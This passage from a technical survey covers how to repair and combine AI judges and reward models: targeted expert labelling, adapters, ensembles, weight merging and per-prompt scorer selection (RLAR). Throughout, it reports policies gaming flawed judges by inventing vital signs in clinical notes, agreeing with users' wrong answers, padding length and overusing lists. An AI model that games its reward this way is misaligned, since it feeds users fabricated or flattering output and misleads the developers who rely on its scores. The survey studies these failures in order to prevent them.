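| Source of the labelled answers | Formula | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | (100 / 0.02) × log(100 / (8 log 20)) | about 7,100 | still fails |
| Envelope | 2 × 101 × log(100 / 0.05) | about 1,540 | suffices |
| Any source | (100 / 2) × log(100 / (8 log 20)) | about 71 | still fails |

"Fails" means that, with 95% probability, at least 12 bad answers still have no label. The actual number would be higher, because only about 71 of the 7,100 ordinary labels would fall on bad answers, some of them repeatedly, leaving roughly half of the bad answers unlabelled. At κ = 4.6, the trained policy would then give a bad answer about a third of the time, compared with 0.01% if the expert had labelled them all.

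Comparing 7,100 labels with 1,540 also understates the advantage, because 7,100 is still too few for ordinary sampling. It would need about 76,000 labels to find all 100 bad answers with the same 95% assurance that the 1,540 labels give.

However, the example doesn't show that the extra weight on rare answers is useful. The judge-trained policy already gives each bad answer a probability of at least 1/200, so by the same argument about 1,520 of its unweighted answers would be enough. No distribution can give all 100 bad answers more than 1/100 each, so weighting could at most halve the number of labels. Nearly all of the benefit comes from sampling after training instead of before.

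The weighting matters more when the judge overrates some bad answers much more than others. In a simulation, the judge gave four bad answers scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The policy trained on the judge mostly wrote the answer scored 8, so labeling the policy's answers corrected that score but left the other three unchanged. With 64 of these labels, regret stayed above 3.4, compared with about 4.0 without correction. With 64 envelope labels, it fell below 0.2.

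This simulation favours the envelope, though, because the researchers set M and S using the true scores and sampled from the envelope directly, which they could do because there were so few possible answers. In the smallest version, drawing from the judge-trained policy and discarding the common answers would have taken about 13 million draws for each answer kept. A developer could also repair the most overrated answer, train again and then look for the next one, but the researchers leave such repeated rounds to future work.

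### Clinical notes with eight labels

In the more realistic of the two main experiments, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. Qwen3-8B judged the notes using a rubric that gave 0 to 2 points for each of nine elements, including vital signs, but did not require these to be true. The judge gave 18 out of 18 to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other invented vital signs. In the transcript, the doctor had said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal.

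OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra served as the expert in place of a doctor and scored eight notes per run. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family, then read the transcripts, the notes, Terra's and the judge's scores, and Terra's reasons, and rewrote the judge's rubric. It could change the rubric only in response to errors in those eight examples. The researchers then used the revised judge to rank 256 notes from the starting policy, formed 32 preference pairs and trained the policy on them with DPO.

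Eight labels are usually enough to reveal a common error but not a rare one. Before training, 1.6% of the notes contained three or more invented vital signs. In one run against the unrepaired judge, the share rose to 23% (15 of 64). At these rates, a random sample of eight notes would include at least one such note 12% of the time before training and 88% of the time after.

The table shows the results after 64 training updates, averaged over three runs, with Terra grading the notes.

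| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality, 0 to 1 | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 0.651 | 1.6% | – |
| Starting policy | 0.589 | 15.1% | 6.72 |
| Judge-trained policy, unweighted | 0.680 | 0.5% | 3.56 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 2.1% | 4.62 |

After 128 updates, the gap between ordinary and envelope labels was wider. With ordinary labels, quality was 0.563 and 19.8% of notes contained invented vital signs, compared with 0.658 and 1.0% with envelope labels. Quality before training was 0.651, and the increase to 0.658 is well within the margin of error, so the repaired judge prevented damage but did not measurably improve the notes.

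Unweighted answers from the judge-trained policy worked at least as well as the envelope. The difference in quality could be chance, but the unweighted notes also had about one fewer unsupported claim each, which is probably not chance. Of the 24 notes chosen, 17 were the same for both methods, because the researchers had set the envelope to keep about 80% of the samples. The discarded notes were the most probable ones. Many of these were probably short, since every additional word lowers a note's total probability, so some of the extra weight may simply have favored longer notes.

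The revised rubrics help explain why ordinary labels failed. In the run whose rubrics the paper prints, the rubric based on ordinary labels penalizes invented vital signs, but usually only by capping the score for that section at 1 out of 2. A note with no vital signs gets 0, so the policy could still gain a point by inventing them. The rubric based on envelope labels gives 0 for any invented set of numbers, which removes the incentive.

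Chance in training also had a large effect. In that run, 13 of 64 notes had three or more invented vital signs after ordinary labels, and none did after envelope labels. When the researchers repeated the training twice with the same labels and rubrics but different random seeds, the gap was much smaller, with a total of 15 of 128 notes after ordinary labels and 10 of 128 after envelope labels.

An earlier run with older models, also using eight labels, showed the same pattern across 1,600 notes per method. Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the expert and edited the rubric. Before training, 0.8% of notes contained severe invention of vital signs. Training raised this to 22.1% with the unrepaired judge and 17.4% with ordinary labels, but lowered it to 0.2% with envelope labels. However, 65% of the envelope-label notes still contained some substantive fabrication, compared with 72% before training.

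### A judge that rewards agreement

The other main experiment used 58 trivia questions with verified answers. A user suggested a wrong answer to each question, and Qwen3.8-27B chose between that answer and the correct one. Its prompt included a fact supporting the correct answer, so it chose wrongly only 3.1% of the time. The judge was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user.

Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the probabilities that ideal training would produce instead of training the policy, which they could do because each question had only two answers. At κ = 4, the unrepaired judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer to one question, and the researchers averaged the results over 512 random selections of labels.

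| Source of the labelled answers | Error after 64 labels | Error after 256 labels | Draws needed to label all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 37.4% | 33.5% | more than 14,000 |
| Judge-trained policy, unweighted | 22.7% | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 20.3% | 2.1% | 450 |

With M = 1.5 and S = 3, the envelope formula makes both answers to a question almost equally likely, however the judge rates them. Choosing labels at random would have given nearly the same result without training a policy or calculating any probabilities.

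The repair rule also makes ordinary labels look less useful than they are. Each question has only one correct answer, so an expert who confirms it has also shown that the other is wrong. But the rule leaves the judge's high score for the wrong answer in place. If the rule also corrected that score, one label per question would repair everything, even with labels from the starting policy. This wouldn't work for clinical notes, because approving one note doesn't show what is wrong with another.

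### How close does the judge have to be?

The theory assumes that the judge is already close to the truth, which the researchers acknowledge a developer typically can't verify. But their settings make this assumption much weaker than it sounds. In the clinical experiment, the judge and the expert both score from 0 to 1, so the judge's error always lies between −1 and 1. Its standard deviation therefore can't exceed 1, and no two errors can differ by more than 2. The researchers set M to 1 and S to at least 2, which allows for any expert, even one who gives 1 whenever the judge gives 0.

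The limits in the trivia experiment are equally wide. The judge's scores run from −1 to 1 and the true scores are 0 or −1, so the errors can differ by at most 3, which is the value of S. The repair worked even though this judge was also far from the truth in any ordinary sense, since it was told to reward the answers that count as wrong.

But with limits this wide, the regret bound is no longer a useful guarantee. For the envelope, the coverage factor is the share of samples kept multiplied by e^(κS). In the clinical experiment, κ was 10 and the target share was 80%, so even the smallest permitted S gives a factor of about 390 million. Quality is measured from 0 to 1, so multiplying the bound by that factor makes it meaningless unless the label error is almost zero. The case for using envelope sampling on real text therefore depends on the experiments.

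Narrower limits would make the bound more informative, but a developer would need evidence for them. The researchers suggest setting M to roughly the judge's typical error on the judge-trained policy's answers, which a labelled sample can estimate. S is harder to estimate because it depends on the judge's worst errors. If the judge badly misjudges 5% of answers, a random sample of eight will include none of them about two-thirds of the time. In practice, the researchers choose S to keep a convenient share of the samples, so its value isn't evidence of the judge's accuracy.

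If the judge is far from the truth because it underrates good answers, the judge-trained policy may stop writing them. In theory the envelope raises their weight again, but a developer who samples from that policy can't keep an answer it never writes. Labelling a few answers from the starting policy as well would be a sensible precaution, although in the simulation with unequal errors, an even mixture of answers from the two policies did no better than answers from the judge-trained policy alone.

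### Training a small adapter instead

Rewriting a rubric changes only the judge's instructions. A developer with more labels can also train a small adapter, which adds a correction to the judge's weights without changing the originals. The usual type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 correction to it has 2 × 16 × 4,096, or about 131,000 (0.8% as many). The developer can store adapters for different tasks and use them with the same judge.

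The "plug-and-play" judge, proposed in 2025, combines a frozen 7-billion-parameter model with a short rubric and an adapter of this kind. The design takes little compute to train, but its reported results need checking. Its paper reports a RewardBench score of 91.5 for the model even without the adapter. *S2J* (2025), which introduces another judge of that size, reports 79.1 for the unadapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and between 80.1 and 88.2 for six 7-billion-parameter judges after training. In *ReasonGRM* (2025), a judge with 32 billion parameters scored 91.4 after training. It would be surprising if a much smaller model matched that with only a prompt. Different prompts or scoring rules might explain some of the gap, but the adapter's benefit is uncertain until somebody resolves the discrepancy.

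*Our Own Jev* (2026) describes a similar judge for coding sessions. It has a rank-16 adapter and a small output layer on a frozen model of 4 or 27 billion parameters. The trained parts make up less than 1% of either model. The judge chooses among fixed options in a single pass, so it takes little compute to run.

Even smaller additions to an existing model can be enough to train a policy. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal representations, to predict whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. A policy trained with a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did better than one trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, and the probe was much faster. But the probe was meant to imitate a judge that takes more compute to run, so it could repeat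 that judge's errors, and the training experiments covered only one family of policies.

A developer could use envelope sampling to choose which answers to label, then train an adapter on those labels. The regret bound applies to any method of recalibration. Eight scores are probably far too few to train even a small adapter, but an editor such as GPT-5.6 Sol can write a general rule from one invented blood pressure reading. Written criticism may also help with adapters, because it explains what was wrong as well as how bad it was. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses critiques from people to train adapters on a frozen judge.

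More labels do not solve the coverage problem if the labeled answers lack the errors that a particular policy will exploit. An adapter trained on public preference pairs may have this problem because it learns from other models' answers, as did the full judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained. Before training an adapter, too, it is probably worth training a trial policy against the existing judge and having the expert label some of that policy's answers.

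## Averaging several reward models or judges

A developer without an expert to point out a scorer's mistakes can score every answer with several reward models or judges and combine the scores. Such an ensemble helps if its members make different mistakes. Suppose one of five reward models gives compliments two extra points and the other four ignore them. The average rises by only 0.4, so the policy gains little from flattery. If all five give compliments two extra points, the average also rises by two, and the ensemble rewards flattery as much as a single model would.

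### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three formulas for k reward models that give the same answer the scores r₁ to rₖ:

mean = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, rₖ

penalised mean = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. The table applies the formulas with λ = 0.5 to answer A, on which three reward models disagree, and answer B, on which they nearly agree.

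| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 1.6, 1.5, 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.007 | 1.50 |

The mean ranks A first, while the other two formulas rank B first. These conservative formulas avoid rewarding an error if the 4 is a mistake, but they reject the better answer if the 0 is the mistake.

Both conservative formulas are hard to apply to reward models from separate projects, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum meaningless. Suppose the third model scores every answer to this prompt ten points lower, which changes none of its preferences. The minimum is now always the third model's score, and the other two have no influence. The mean falls by the same amount for every answer, so it still ranks the answers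 in the same order. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a term to the training loss that pulls scores towards zero. With downloaded models, a developer could instead subtract each model's average within the prompt, as in *DARC*.

The scale of the scores also matters. Doubling all the scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so A's penalised mean would fall from 0.67 to −1.33. A value of λ that suits one set of reward models may therefore be far too high for another. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead, which doubles along with the mean.

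### The two founding experiments

Coste and colleagues needed to know the true quality of every answer, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It labelled answers to 46,000 prompts, and they trained much smaller reward models on the labels. The five models in each ensemble differed only in the random starting values of the scoring head and the order of the training data. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

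They first tested best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With clean labels, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final quality by about 30% over a single reward model, and with noisy labels by about 75%. As n grew, quality eventually fell with the plain mean and noisy labels, which is reward hacking, but it did not fall with the minimum or the penalised mean.

Under PPO, the conservative formulas reduced reward hacking, and adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. Preventing hacking with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced quality.

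Random label noise is a fairly mild test, though, because real annotators also make systematic errors, such as favouring long answers. Every reward model trained on their labels can learn those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for two of their three tasks and were less optimistic.

They also varied how much the members of an ensemble had in common. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each five times. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test answers. But two reward models from different pretraining runs usually picked different answers in best-of-16, and disagreement increased as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

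When the largest single reward models picked best-of-n summaries of Reddit posts, their picks beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Ensembles also did better under a separate PaLM-2 judge, but that judge detected more reward hacking. The formula for combining scores made little difference, though the plain mean was usually the best or close to it and the minimum was worse overall.

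Even the ensembles with separate pretraining rewarded some bad habits:

- About half of a chat policy's answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong.

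All the members of the ensembles rewarded these changes, so the ensembles didn't prevent them. Reward models' scores tend to differ on borderline answers similar to their training data. On answers far from that data, the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so close agreement between their scores doesn't show that an unusual answer is good.

### Do public scorers make independent errors?

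Both teams trained their own ensemble members, so they could control how the members differed. A developer who downloads reward models has to accept whatever independence they happen to have. For J scorers with equally large errors, the benefit of averaging depends on ρ, the average correlation between the errors of two scorers:

error variance of the average = error variance of one scorer × ( 1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J )

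Averaging five scorers with independent errors (ρ = 0) cuts the error variance to 20% of a single scorer's. If the errors correlate at ρ = 0.6, the variance only falls to 68% (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8).

| Correlation | 2 scorers | 5 scorers | 20 scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.39 | 70% | 51% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 62% |

Adding more scorers can never reduce the variance below their correlation, ρ. At a correlation of 0.6, averaging five scorers reduces the variance about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones.

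The middle row uses the correlation that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured among nine judges. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the one chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6.

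The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates were predicted to be right about 94% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli picked the best judge using the same results, which slightly overstates its accuracy, but probably not by 6.5 points. On the preference pairs of RewardBench, the nine judges were again equivalent to about two independent judges.

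Some of the correlation may come from the answer key. Kohli deliberately included items on which the annotators were divided, and when they split almost evenly, the majority label is close to arbitrary. Every judge that chose the other label is then marked wrong on the same item. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found substantial correlation on ordinary multiple-choice tests, with 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so selecting the best judges may also mean selecting judges that tend to make the same mistakes.

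Reward models could in principle be more varied than judges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five public ones: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. All five preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer contained this kind of hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Averaging the five models' scores would keep this bias.

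The models' length biases, by contrast, ran in opposite directions on school maths. The DeBERTa model gave higher scores to long solutions, while several of the newer models gave correct solutions lower scores for being long. Averaging could partly cancel these errors, but the DeBERTa model was no better than chance at telling right from wrong solutions of normal length, so including it would also add a lot of noise.

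Fein and colleagues didn't calculate how strongly the five models' errors correlate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) estimated this for public scorers from three model families and found that a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent scorers. The panel could be worth more than that, because the study used another learned scorer to measure true quality, and any mistake by that scorer looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

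These results give little reason to assume that reward models and judges make independent errors. Popular reward models often start from the same Llama or Qwen models, and their developers draw on the same public preference data. The two earlier Skywork reward models, for instance, filtered preference pairs no better together than the stronger one did alone. Choosing reward models or judges with different base models and preference data should help, but anyone averaging them would still need to measure their errors on labelled answers.

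### What optimisation does to a shared error

The August 2026 analysis by Afrin and Shihab connects error correlation with reward hacking. In its simplest form, each scorer's error has a part that all scorers share and an individual part that is independent of the others. Then

error variance of the average = shared variance + individual variance / J

expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1)/J

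Disagreement here means the variance of the scores for one answer, which Coste and colleagues penalised. The shared part doesn't appear in the second line. For example, suppose there are two panels of five scorers, and each scorer has a total error variance of 1.

| Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
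| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

A developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would get the one with more than twice the error variance. A variance penalty doesn't fix this, because it lowers the scores of answers the panel disagrees on but doesn't correct an error its members share.

Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose five reward models all give bulleted answers one undeserved point. Their scores would be the same if bullets really made answers one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so finding a shared error requires either outside evidence, such as a verifier or an expert's labels, or an assumption about the errors.

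Their guarantee concerns best-of-n. Let v be the error variance of the average. The chosen answer's overstatement is the amount by which its average score exceeds its true quality, leaving aside any offset common to all answers to the prompt. The loss is how much better the best of the n answers was than the chosen one. They prove that

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log n)

expected loss ≤ 2 × √(2v log n)

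If one scorer has an error variance of 1 and n is 32, five independent scorers give limits of 1.18 and 2.35. At a correlation of 0.6, the limits rise to 2.17 and 4.34. Raising n, the number of answers, from 32 to 1,024 increases both limits by only 41%. These are worst-case figures. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the average loss never exceeded 12% of its limit.

The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. It also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if that assumption holds whatever the search has already found. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition because the policy moves towards answers on which the scorers fail. Afrin and Shihab therefore don't extend the guarantee to full policy training.

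They also did not obtain a useful guarantee for a real task. For scores with a fixed range, they derived a version that estimates v from labelled answers, then applied it to school maths with 80 pairs of answers. Every limit was as wide as the range, so none of them ruled anything out. They estimate that useful precision would take about 100,000 pairs.

The same maths problems also allowed a direct comparison of formulas. A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five public scorers chose among them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Of these, the plain mean picked a correct answer for 12, the minimum and a variance-type penalty for 13 each, and the best single scorer, selected on other problems, for 9, so every method missed most of the problems it could have got right. A difference of one problem is too small to show which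 formula is better. The five-member ensemble picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single scorers did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models needs five times the memory and compute of one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoided this by averaging the models' weights equally into a single reward model. As with the maths and image models merged earlier, all the reward models must come from the same pretrained model. The researchers trained them on the same preference data, in different orders and with slightly different settings. They also started them from different checkpoints of one supervised training run to make them more varied.

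The merged model approximates averaging scores with less compute, and it can also reduce the effect of wrong preference labels. Each training run memorises the wrong labels in its own way, while the runs learn general patterns more similarly. Averaging the weights therefore tends to keep the shared patterns and weaken the memorised labels. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging scores preserved the memorisation. The advantage of merging applies to random label errors. If most annotators favoured long answers, the runs would share that preference and merging would tend to keep it.

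They also trained summarisation policies with reinforcement learning. A policy trained with the merged reward model had a win rate of 79.4% against one trained with a single reward model, according to the automatic measure they treated as ground truth. Merging more models, up to ten, raised peak quality and delayed the collapse from reward hacking, but this does not prove that a longer run would be safe.

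Weight averaging requires downloaded reward models to share a common ancestor, which conflicts with the need for them to make different errors. Eisenstein and colleagues got their best ensembles from models with separate pretraining runs, whose weights can't sensibly be averaged. A developer could try merging the reward models from Skywork AI and the Allen Institute that descend from Llama 3.1 8B. But those models come from separate projects and have separately trained scoring heads, whereas the models averaged in *WARM* came from one coordinated set of runs. The merged model would need testing like any new reward model.

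### Learning how much to trust each judge

A plain average gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Several recent methods leave the judges frozen and learn how to combine their scores. These methods have succeeded mainly in evaluation, where the task is to match people's scores for a fixed set of answers, and the studies below didn't use the combined scores to train a policy.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, used ten judges, each with a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness or conciseness. They trained two small models that each turn the ten scores into one. The first converts each judge's score using a separate curve for that judge and adds the results, and the second is a neural network. The target scores came from a Llama model that played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and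 a chief executive.

| Method | Share of variation in the target scores explained |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 35.3% |
| Plain average of ten judges | 49.8% |
| Average, with a fitted linear rescaling | 54.4% |
| One curve per judge | 57.5% |
| Small neural network | 57.8% |

More than half of the gain over the plain average came from rescaling it. Rescaling brings the numbers closer to the target but would not change best-of-n selection or the advantages in GRPO. Only the remaining gain of about three points could matter in training.

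These judges also measured different qualities, so the learned weights both cancel errors and reflect how much the simulated characters valued clarity relative to truthfulness. The harmlessness judge contributed very little to the predictions. That may be reasonable for a dataset with few dangerous requests, but a policy trained on the combined score could become more harmful with almost no drop in that score.

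Other methods learn each judge's reliability without any target scores. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extended the Bradley-Terry formula for judges that compare answers in pairs. In their version, the probability that judge k prefers answer i to answer j is

σ( (sᵢ − sⱼ) / tₖ )

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the qualities of the two answers and tₖ is the judge's noise level. With a quality gap of 2, a judge with t = 1 should prefer the better answer with a probability of 88%, and a judge with t = 3 with only 66%. The method finds the qualities and noise levels that best fit all the comparisons together. If every judge has the same noise level, fitting the formula amounts to averaging the judges' probabilities first.

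The method assigns a high noise level to judges that contradict themselves, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. On benchmarks of generated text such as summaries, it consistently agreed with human scores better than plain averaging did. It also beat a correction that used human labels to adjust each judge's confidence. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate, and if most judges have the same bias, the method can treat the biased majority as reliable and the one accurate judge as noisy, because it has no outside evidence either.

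*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, October 2026) uses human scores as that outside evidence and sets the weights separately for each answer. It combines six frozen judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters each. Each judge gives a probability for every possible score, and a small network uses these probabilities to set that judge's weight. The method then takes a weighted geometric mean of the judges' probabilities. If two equally weighted judges put the probability of a score of 5 at 0.60 and 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.305, but the geometric mean is only 0.077 (before the final rescaling). A single very low probability therefore lowers the result sharply, much as a single low score does when the minimum is used.

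Over ten test settings, the learned weights had an average rank correlation with human scores of 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weights on the same judges. Fixed weights that allowed for correlated errors reached 0.341, as did the best single judge in each setting, and the learned weights' gains over both could be due to chance. Adding six settings strengthened the comparison with the best single judge. Over all 16, the learned weights were ahead by 0.039 on average and did better in 12. The best judge differed between settings and was identified afterwards, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably have done worse.

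All of these weights come from a fixed set of answers, so a policy in training would be a harder test for them. If the weights change from answer to answer, the policy could raise its score by exploiting a judge's errors or by writing answers for which the network gives more weight to a lenient judge.

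## Choosing a reward model for each prompt

Averaging scores means running every scorer on every answer, including scorers that are bad at the task. A developer with a reward model for translation and an answer checker for maths would probably do better by sending each prompt to the one that suits it, and would also save compute. But this requires a way to decide which scorer to trust on each prompt before knowing which answers are good.

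*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to choose the reward model for each prompt. The agent is a language model that can search the web and write and run programs. It starts with only one scorer in its library, the 8-billion-parameter, Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2, and adds others as new kinds of prompt come up in training.

### How the library grows

The agent works from a prompt, an answer and a reference answer.

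1. It decides whether the library already has a suitable scorer. If so, it picks one by comparing the task with the scorers' written descriptions.
2. If nothing fits and the task depends on meaning or taste, it looks for a public reward model on Hugging Face. It discards search results that aren't reward models or that output text instead of a score, ranks the rest, downloads the best match with up to about 10 billion parameters, and writes the code to run it.
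3. If nothing fits and a program could check the answers, it writes that program. It first lists up to five possible schemes and then implements the best one. For maths, the program might extract the final number and compare it with the reference. For translation, it might compute BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation.
4. It tests the new scorer before adding it. A program has to run on a made-up example and return a number. For a downloaded model, the agent compares the description it has written for the library with the model's own documentation.

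When the search finds no specialised reward model, the Skywork model does the scoring. This happened often with essays, for which hardly any public reward models exist.

In one count, the agent wrote 118 programs, and 112 ran. It also found 21 candidate reward models and got 10 working. The other 11 were too large, had the wrong kind of output or were poorly documented. Four of the 10 belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so the library was less varied than its size suggests.

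### Results on maths, code, translation and chat

Feng and colleagues trained two policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO for 80 steps. The roughly 11,000 training prompts included 3,000 maths problems, 2,585 programming exercises, 3,000 translations and 2,500 chat prompts. The table shows the average score over nine tests, four of them from sources not in the training data, and the separate scores on two of the maths tests.

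| Scorer used in training | Llama, average | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, average | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 60.5 | 29.1 | 32.0 | 19.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-based | 23.5 | 11.3 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen-based | 31.7 | 16.2 | 33.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 |
| Seed-X, a reward model for translation | 17.3 | 1.2 | 35.1 | 0.0 | 72.6 |
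| Skywork-Critic, a small judge | 34.1 | 44.6 | 39.1 | 51.7 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 72.0 | 45.9 | 92.0 | 56.2 |
| Rewards designed by hand | 33.6 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 95.3 | 53.8 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 73.6 | 47.2 | 93.7 | 59.8 |

RLAR had the highest average with both policies. The paper reports relative improvements over the untrained policies of 10.4% for Llama and 61.9% for Qwen, which correspond to 3.9 and 18.0 points. More than a third of Llama's gain comes from solving four more AIME problems out of 60. About four fifths of Qwen's gain comes from the maths tests.

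The Qwen policies trained with the three reward models scored zero on GSM8K because they used the wrong answer format, not because they lost their mathematical ability. GSM8K prompts specified four hash marks before the final answer, while the competition problems specified a box around it. The policies learned to use the box everywhere, so the test marked every GSM8K answer wrong. Their scores on the competition problems rose at the same time, and the highest of all, 72.6, came from training with a reward model for translation.

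So the reward models failed to enforce an explicit instruction that a few lines of code could have checked. This matters to users, because software that looks for the hash marks would find no answer. But the failure is weak evidence about whether the models can recognise correct maths, and it doesn't contradict the result from Yin and colleagues, whose policy learned competition maths about as well from Skywork-Reward-V2 as from a verifier. Format may also explain Llama's fall on GSM8K, since its competition scores dropped much less, but Feng and colleagues describe the problem only for Qwen.

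Some of RLAR's gain probably has the same explanation. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 32.0 on GSM8K, about the same as the half-billion-parameter policy in Wang's experiments. It scored 19.8 on competition maths, where Yin and colleagues measured 71.6 for a Qwen3 model half its size. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model can do much better, so it was presumably using the wrong format or reaching the length limit before it gave an answer. Learning to avoid these failures is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than a 61.9% improvement suggests.

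### How much of the gain comes from the agent?

The hand-designed rewards are the most informative comparison, because they are roughly what we might expect a perfect agent to choose. They were exact matching for maths, tests for code, an equal mix of BLEU and Seed-X for translation, and the Llama-based Skywork model for chat. These rewards did nearly as well as RLAR with Qwen, but with Llama they left the policy worse than before training. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 60.5 to 42.4, even though the training reward and the test both checked for the right number.

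Feng and colleagues attribute RLAR's advantage over the hand-designed rewards to more thorough programs, with additional test cases and format checks. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why training on the right answers made Llama less accurate. The average length of Llama's answers also halved, so it may have stopped writing out its working. Something seems to have gone wrong in the training run itself. The paper gives one result per method without a margin of error, so a similar problem could account for differences of a few points elsewhere in the table.

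GPT-5 also ran the agent, wrote reference answers where the datasets had no human-written ones, and produced the chat scores and half of the translation score. This probably helped the policies trained with GPT-5 as judge, because they had been trained to score well with the same model. They had the best chat scores (71.3 for Llama and 78.3 for Qwen, compared with 67.0 and 74.8 for RLAR), and their answers were nearly 50% longer than RLAR's. RLAR's lead comes mostly from maths and code, where GPT-5 did no grading, so this bias can't explain it.

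RLAR therefore still depends on a very strong model, but uses it less. A training run took 23.7 million GPT-5 tokens, compared with about 120 million when GPT-5 judged the answers, a saving of 80%. GPU time fell from 288 to 72 hours. The saving presumably comes from choosing a scorer for a prompt instead of writing a verdict on each of its eight answers. (The researchers also kept eight separate GPUs for running the reward models.)

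Removing the agent's programs considerably lowered scores on GSM8K and the programming exercises, and removing the downloaded reward models lowered scores on chat and translation. Picking a scorer at random from the finished library lowered nearly every score. The programs had a much smaller role in another count in the paper, where 96.4% of calls went to reward models and 52.5% went to the default Skywork model alone. But that count seems to cover a different mix of tasks, including summaries and essays, so it probably understates how much the programs contributed in the main experiment.

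### Picking among 50 reward models

A separate experiment tested selection without training a policy. The agent read roughly 400 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three bad ones, and chose one of 50 public reward models to score them. It saw information about the models but not their scores.

| Method | Questions passed |
|---|---|
| Random choice of reward model | 78.39% |
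| Best single reward model | 87.19% |
| Average of the top 2 | 87.44% |
| Average of the top 10 | 77.89% |
| Average of all 50 | 51.51% |
| Selection by GPT-4o | 88.19% |
| Selection by GPT-5.1 | 90.44% |
| Perfect selection | 93.47% |

GPT-5.1 beat the best single reward model by 13 questions. Perfect selection would have gained 25, so the agent got about half of the possible gain. GPT-4o's lead was only four questions, which could easily be chance.

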